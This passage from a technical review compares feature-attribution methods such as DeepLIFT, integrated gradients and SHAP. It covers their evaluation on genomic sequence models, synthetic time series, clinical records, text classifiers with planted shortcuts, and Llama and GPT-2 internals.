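| LRP | 45.1% | 46.7% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 46.0% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | 37.4% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 32.8% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 43.1% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Deconvnet | 27.8% | 27.2% | 60.2% | 1.9% |
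| Kernel SHAP | 7.0% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

Ozbulak and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it had the highest overall result, but its lead over integrated gradients was less than one percentage point on a single type of network. If they used basic LRP on a ReLU network, its scores would be practically the same as those of gradient × input, as the earlier comparison showed. They did not test gradient × input separately, so it may have performed just as well as LRP.

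Most of the successes involved stop codons, which tell the cell to stop building the protein. A mutation that creates one soon after the start is strong evidence against a real start site, and four methods found more than 96% of these mutations. DeepLIFT did as well as the others on them. Its lower overall result came mainly from the Kozak sequence, where it found 32.8% of the mutations, compared with 46.0% for integrated gradients. Ozbulak and colleagues used Captum, so their DeepLIFT scores came from the Rescale rule. The RevealCancel rule might have given a different result.

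For the other mutations after the start, no method did much better than chance, which is about 1.5% for a random position to fall in a given codon. The scores could still be right. If a sequence has a logit of 0.1, a mutation that lowers it by 0.2 changes the answer, but another part of the sequence may still contribute −3. A good method should then give that other part the largest score. The test is therefore most useful for mutations with a strong effect, such as new stop codons.

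The mutations were simulated, and their importance was judged by the network's output. The results therefore show how well the scores matched the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether the model predicted what would happen in a cell.

### Comparisons with measured mutations

Laboratory measurements can test a model's predictions as well as the explanations of them. In a massively parallel reporter assay, biologists attach thousands of DNA sequences to copies of a gene and measure how active each sequence makes the gene. If the sequences include every single-letter mutant of one enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity), biologists can compare the measurements directly with in silico mutagenesis.

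Contribution scores are harder to compare with such data, because an enhancer may contain two copies of a motif and need only one. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, which applied DeepLIFT to networks trained on reporter assays, notes that such redundancy occurs in noncoding DNA. Breaking either copy alone may then have no measured effect, while DeepLIFT still divides the credit between them. The scores would disagree with the measurements even if the network and DeepLIFT both worked as intended. It is therefore better to compare measured effects with in silico mutagenesis to test the network, and then compare in silico mutagenesis with the importance scores to test how well the scores predict the effects of single mutations.

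*Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* made the first of these comparisons. It compared mutation effects predicted by DeepLiver, a network trained on regulatory DNA from the liver, with laboratory measurements for six enhancers. Three sets of measurements came from living animals and three from a human liver cell line. The study used in silico mutagenesis for this comparison, although it also computed contribution scores using SHAP with 500 random sequences as references. Agreement in this test therefore supports the network's predictions but does not show that the contribution maps are right.

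Differences between experiments make these comparisons still harder to interpret. Nagai and colleagues point out that assays differ in noise, bias and range, even when they measure the same biology. A network trained on DNA in its normal place in the genome may therefore not match reporter assay results for reasons unrelated to its importance scores. Systematic tests are also scarce. *A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models* notes that few studies have compared both how well these models predict and how well people can interpret them.

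### Motifs found with BPNet

BPNet, a convolutional network for protein binding, gave much more encouraging results than the audit. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained it on the binding of four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse stem cells. BPNet predicts a binding signal for every letter in a 1,000-letter window, rather than a yes-or-no answer for the whole sequence.

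The measurements came from ChIP-nexus, an experiment that trims the DNA around a bound protein to show the protein's position much more precisely than earlier methods. Avsec and colleagues then used DeepLIFT to score the letters and TF-MoDISco to combine recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs. They found 51 patterns, chose 11 representative binding motifs from them, and mapped 241,005 sites in 147,974 regions.

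The DeepLIFT scores helped separate binding motifs from repeated DNA. Eighteen of the patterns were more than 40 letters long, and most matched remnants of virus-like sequences that had copied themselves throughout the genome. Letter counts alone made the whole repeated sequence look important because its copies were nearly identical. The DeepLIFT scores were high only for the shorter parts that affected the predicted binding.

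Several checks supported the motifs. One of the highest-scoring stretches was an Oct4–Sox2 site that earlier experiments had mapped to exactly the same position. The 11 motifs also appeared when Avsec and colleagues trained five networks on different subsets of the data. On chromosomes kept out of training, the BPNet sites matched more ChIP-nexus footprints (the marks of bound proteins) than sites found by two standard motif programs, MEME and HOMER, did.

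The footprints came from the same experiment as the training data, so a separate experiment provides stronger evidence. Other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and measured which regions of DNA became less accessible. BPNet's highest-ranked Oct4–Sox2 and Sox2 sites overlapped these regions more often than the highest-ranked sites from MEME or HOMER. Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR gene editing to make point mutations, and the results confirmed a prediction about how the proteins help one another bind. The prediction came from simulated changes to motif spacing, so these results mainly support the network and only indirectly the DeepLIFT scores.

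Avsec and colleagues compared their approach with ordinary motif searches, so none of these checks shows that DeepLIFT was better than gradients or integrated gradients. They show that DeepLIFT can produce useful motifs when the network has learned precise binding patterns. Training on detailed binding signals was essential for an accurate motif map, and networks trained only on bound and unbound labels did worse. The audit used such labels, which may be one reason its results were so different.

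### From scores to a motif catalogue

*JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of the motif database, uses the same combination of tools on a larger scale. It includes motifs for 240 human proteins that its curators found with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. They kept patterns only if laboratory experiments outside cells also supported them. This filter makes the catalogue more reliable, but it also means that the number of motifs cannot be used to estimate how often the scores produced a wrong pattern.

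Filtering matters because contribution scores can suggest motifs that further checks don't support. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, scores from networks trained on mouse stem cells suggested an Oct4 motif. The researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis because it did not appear consistently when they trained on different parts of the data, and its 132 mapped sites had poor ChIP-nexus footprints.

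A pattern that appears consistently can still be an artefact. Some experiments find accessible DNA with an enzyme called DNase I, which cuts certain letter combinations more easily than others. In an example from *ChromBPNet*, a network learned this preference, and its contribution scores highlighted the letters the enzyme favours. After the researchers trained a separate model of the enzyme's bias and removed its effect, the scores highlighted motifs for CTCF and another protein, ZBTB7A. Two other corrections left traces of the preference in the scores. Here the scores were useful for revealing a fault in the model that a biologist could then fix.

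### How researchers usually check their scores

Few studies check their scores as thoroughly as the BPNet study did. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on interpretable machine learning in genomics. Of these, 86% used only one interpretation method, and nearly half relied on judging whether the results made sense. Only about 100 papers (2.81%) tested the interpretations in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, usually without reporting how many others the researchers had examined.

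These figures come from a broad search that included papers on proteins and gene expression, many of which probably did not use DNA sequence models. Zhou and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the papers and record the results. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model on the type of validation 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that laboratory tests are rare, but with a 4% error rate, 2.81% is not a precise estimate.

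The small number of examples is a serious weakness because even a failing method can produce a few convincing maps. Han and Kim found that for most sequences, the highest-scoring stretch either covered nearly the whole binding site or missed it. For TBP, the average overlap was 0.013. If the overlap in each map were all or nothing, 1,000 sequences would provide about 13 perfect examples to choose from.

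## How do the methods fare on time series and text?

No scoring method has consistently performed best on time series or text. The ranking depends on the network, the data and how researchers remove parts of the input, and several of the main comparisons omit DeepLIFT. Neither field has an equivalent of a database of binding sites, so researchers either plant a signal in the data or change the input and measure how the output responds.

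### Planted signals in time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated samples that resemble readings from 50 sensors at 50 successive moments. They filled each 50-by-50 grid with random noise, then added 1 to a chosen set of numbers for the positive class or subtracted 1 for the negative class. In the design called Middle Box, the altered numbers formed a box in the middle of the grid. In Moving Box, the box changed position from sample to sample. In other designs, the altered numbers covered only a few moments or a few sensors, or the class depended on their position. Combining each design with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets.

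They trained two kinds of LSTM, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides its detectors along the time axis only. They report results for networks with accuracy above 95%. The ten scoring methods included the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and several methods that remove or shuffle inputs. A random ranking served as a control.

Ismail and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could replace high-scoring numbers with fresh noise of the same kind, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs of most deletion tests. They also measured precision (the share of the highlighted numbers that carry signal) and recall (the share of the signal that a method highlights), weighting both by score. For example, if a method highlights two informative numbers with scores of 6 and 3 and one noise number with a score of 1, its weighted precision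 is 9/10, while a simple count would give 2/3.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of scoring method did. The methods showed no clear differences, and many results were close to random. For LSTMs, replacing the highest-scoring input values lowered accuracy about as much as replacing random ones. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was not a reliable sign of a good map.

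Low recall may not be an error because, as with planted motifs, a network may not need the whole signal. With independent noise, the sum of three informative numbers has the right sign 95.8% of the time, and a Middle Box sample contains more than 875 of them. Low precision is harder to justify, because the numbers outside the box carry no information about the class.

### The right moment but the wrong sensor

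In the most common error, the methods found the informative moments but highlighted almost every sensor at those moments, including sensors that recorded only noise.

On the same data, an ordinary convolutional network that took the whole grid as an image gave clearer maps, which picked out the right sensors. Ismail and colleagues also fed images of handwritten digits to a TCN. The maps were clear when the 784 pixels were arranged as a single sequence, but much harder to read when they were arranged as two sequences of 392 or 28 sequences of 28. They conclude that the methods confuse time with features when the input has both, but do not identify the exact mechanism.

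A very small network can produce this error. Suppose it adds the readings of two sensors, A and B, at each moment, squares the sum, and adds up the squares over time. The gradient for each sensor is twice the sum at that moment, so the two gradients are always equal. If A reads 1 and B reads 0 at the first moment, both gradients are 2. If A reads 4 and B reads 1 at the second moment, both gradients are 10, although A accounts for most of the sum.

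### Rescaling in two steps

To separate time from features, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any scoring method:

1. Set all the sensors at one moment to 0, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the time relevance of that moment.
2. At each moment whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one sensor at a time to 0 and again add up the changes. The total is the feature relevance of that sensor.
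3. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score.

In the example with two sensors, masking the first moment changes two gradients from 2 to 0, so its time relevance is 4. Masking the second changes two gradients from 10 to 0, so its time relevance is 20. With a threshold of 10, only the second moment goes on to the next step. Setting A to 0 at that moment lowers both gradients from 10 to 2, a total change of 16. Setting B to 0 lowers them from 10 to 8, a total change of 4. The final scores are 16 × 20 = 320 for A and 4 × 20 = 80 for B.

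Gradient × input would also have separated the sensors here, with scores of 40 and 10, in the same ratio. Rescaling the plain gradient fails in a linear model because masking an input doesn't change the derivatives, so every final score is 0.

Rescaling improved the gradient's results on the benchmark. The table gives two measures for the TCN on each dataset. The first is the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is better. The second is the area under the curve of accuracy as noise replaces the highest-scoring numbers, where lower is better.

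| Method | Middle Box, precision–recall | Middle Box, accuracy | Moving Box, precision–recall | Moving Box, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

Even the best values are low. More than 35% of the numbers in each sample carried signal, so picking numbers at random would give about that precision, although an area under a curve isn't strictly comparable with a single precision. DeepSHAP did better than the plain gradient on precision and recall, but Ismail and colleagues don't report either for plain DeepLIFT.

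Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad, probably because its random noise changes the scores from one map to the next even without masking. Rescaling also takes much more computation. With 50 moments and 50 sensors, it needs up to 2,550 maps per sample, or 300 if only a tenth of the moments pass the threshold. A version that masks each sensor once over the whole series needs 100 maps.

### Clinical records

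In 2026, Fan and colleagues compared the methods on real hospital records. These records contain no planted signal, and the study left out the plain gradient and rescaling, so it does not repeat the earlier benchmark. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) with three networks: a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageNet with an added attention layer. For each task, they explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

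The comparison measured how far the predicted probability fell when the features a method ranked as relevant were removed, and how far it fell when the other features were removed instead. A good method should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second, so the score was the first fall multiplied by one minus the second. Falls of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, give 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The comparison then counted how often each method beat the others over the nine pairs of task and network.

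| Method | Beat random scores | Beat DeepLIFT | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | – | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Integrated gradients stood out in this study, whereas Ismail and colleagues had found no clear ranking. The evidence against DeepLIFT is weaker than the evidence for integrated gradients. A method no better than random would win six or more of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time, and all nine about one time in 500. This calculation is rough because the nine comparisons share data and network designs, and the counts ignore the size of each win.

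All three cases in which DeepLIFT did worse than random scores involved networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation conflicts with self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate for a change in an earlier part. Another possible cause is that the software lacked suitable DeepLIFT rules for the products and softmax in attention.

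For networks with attention, Fan and colleagues recommend a method by Chefer and colleagues that weights the attention maps by their gradients. It beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster. One of its two losses was on the transformer's predictions of length of stay, which were less than half as accurate as those of the other two networks.

### Planted shortcuts in text

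Text classifiers sometimes learn shortcuts, such as judging a film review by the words "3 out of 10" and ignoring the rest. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers at Google planted shortcuts of this kind to see which methods would reveal them. They added new tokens to a network's vocabulary and inserted them in extra training examples, which made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three types of shortcut:

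- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

For the shortcuts with two tokens, they also put one of the tokens in some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither token was enough by itself.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On texts where only the shortcut determined the label, every network trained with shortcuts was at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were right half the time. The networks trained with shortcuts must therefore have used the planted tokens, so the ground truth about what the model uses is stronger here than in the DNA simulations with less accurate networks.

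The main measure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* was precision, the share of the shortcut tokens that a method ranked at the top. The table gives the paper's results for BERT on short film reviews with a shortcut based on word order.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

The best result came from the plain gradient, but only with a suitable way to reduce it to one number per word. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components. The L2 norm squares them, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Some researchers take the mean of the components instead, or add up gradient × input over the word's coordinates. Take two words with vectors of length two:

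| Gradient | Word vector | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 8 |

Both norms rank the first word higher, while the mean and gradient × input rank the second word higher. In one real sentence, "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient × input.

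The test may favour norms because they are never negative. A shortcut token with a large negative score goes to the bottom of a signed ranking, even though a large score of either sign means the token matters. BERT also normalizes each word's vector near the start of the network, and gradient × input tends to cancel out at a normalization layer, as explained earlier. This could have lowered the precision of gradient × input without affecting the gradient norm in the same way.

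The tests also covered LSTMs, longer reviews and a dataset of toxic comments. Most methods could find a single planted token, but not all reliably found a pair. A method that worked well for one network did not always work for the other, so the recommendation to use the L2 norm applies only to BERT classifiers that read a single text. The tests did not include DeepLIFT.

### Removing words from Llama's input

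Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent language model with 8 billion parameters that predicts the next token of a text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on this model using factual statements to complete, questions about a paragraph, and film reviews.

The text evaluation replaced the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. It then kept those tokens, replaced the others with zeros, and measured the probability again. The total score is the second probability minus the first, summarized over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

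| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random scores on two of the three datasets, although its L2 norm had found every planted shortcut in BERT. Averaging the attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which sends a representation of the predicted token backward through a simplified version of the network, did best. They did not test DeepLIFT, and its rank can't be inferred from the results for the other methods.

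### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026) included DeepLIFT in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They corrected a flaw in an earlier test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less even if the scores are meaningless. For example, on film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for how well those words preserved the output, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and got 0.087.

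Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, average 0.53 and keep the same order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. Sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when they are more likely to be removed.

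One study tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using five text datasets. DeepLIFT, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients were almost tied on sufficiency. Their averages ranged from 0.500 to 0.505 on one model and from 0.458 to 0.467 on the other, while random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365. DeepLIFT had the highest average comprehensiveness of the four on both models, at 0.887 and 0.517, but random scores reached 0.779 and 0.499. On short film reviews, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was lower than that of random scores on both models.

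DeepLIFT and gradient × input scored within 0.01 of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and measure. This would be expected if the software had no DeepLIFT rule for most of the operations and used ordinary derivatives instead. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well DeepLIFT would perform on these models with a full set of rules.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than on the other datasets. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550, slightly below DeepLIFT at 0.552 and raw attention at 0.567. Most methods clearly beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the tokens.

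### Deleting words or replacing them

A method can pass or fail a test depending on how the test treats the tokens the method ranks low. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the method beat at preserving the prediction, so a useless method should score about 50%.

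They tested attention weights and the gradient, but not DeepLIFT, on seven language models and four English datasets. Deletion and replacement disagreed most for attention in a Llama 3.2 model, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, attention in the same model had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, attention's two win rates fell on different sides of 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for a positive result.

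With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had win rates below 50%, most of them for the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty call these worse than random, but several were between 47% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and only two were below 40%. The random selections are still useful, because without them a researcher can't tell whether a large change in the output comes from deleting important words or just from deleting many words.

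They also compared the highlighted words with words that people marked as reasons for the answer. For three models, the overlap had practically no correlation with the win rate, so a map that looks sensible to a reader may be no more faithful than one that looks odd.

### Features inside GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores for a network's internal features instead of its input words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They applied one with 32,768 features to the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and trained small classifiers to use these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

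In one experiment, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × difference from reference scored the 116 input features of a classifier with one hidden layer. Each feature was then increased separately inside GPT-2 to measure the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The rank correlations between the three methods' scores were 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28 for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × difference. None of the methods significantly predicted the direction of the effects.

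Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods can't replace an intervention, but the low correlations don't show that the scores were wrong. The scores explain the small classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's next-word prediction. The classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses for that prediction, and then even a perfect explanation of the classifier would fail the test.

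Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences for each of two tests, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment or deleting the only sentiment word. They then measured how well the scores separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones. The result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The definition of the scores may also contribute, because a feature that has become inactive is often close to its reference value and so gets a low score.

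*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to train the scores. The method repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-scoring internal components, replaces the others with values from a different prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On a benchmark with four language models, the resulting rankings preserved the models' behaviour better than those from gradient × input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. The comparison did not include DeepLIFT. Part of the advantage comes from training on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The method also requires new training for each task.
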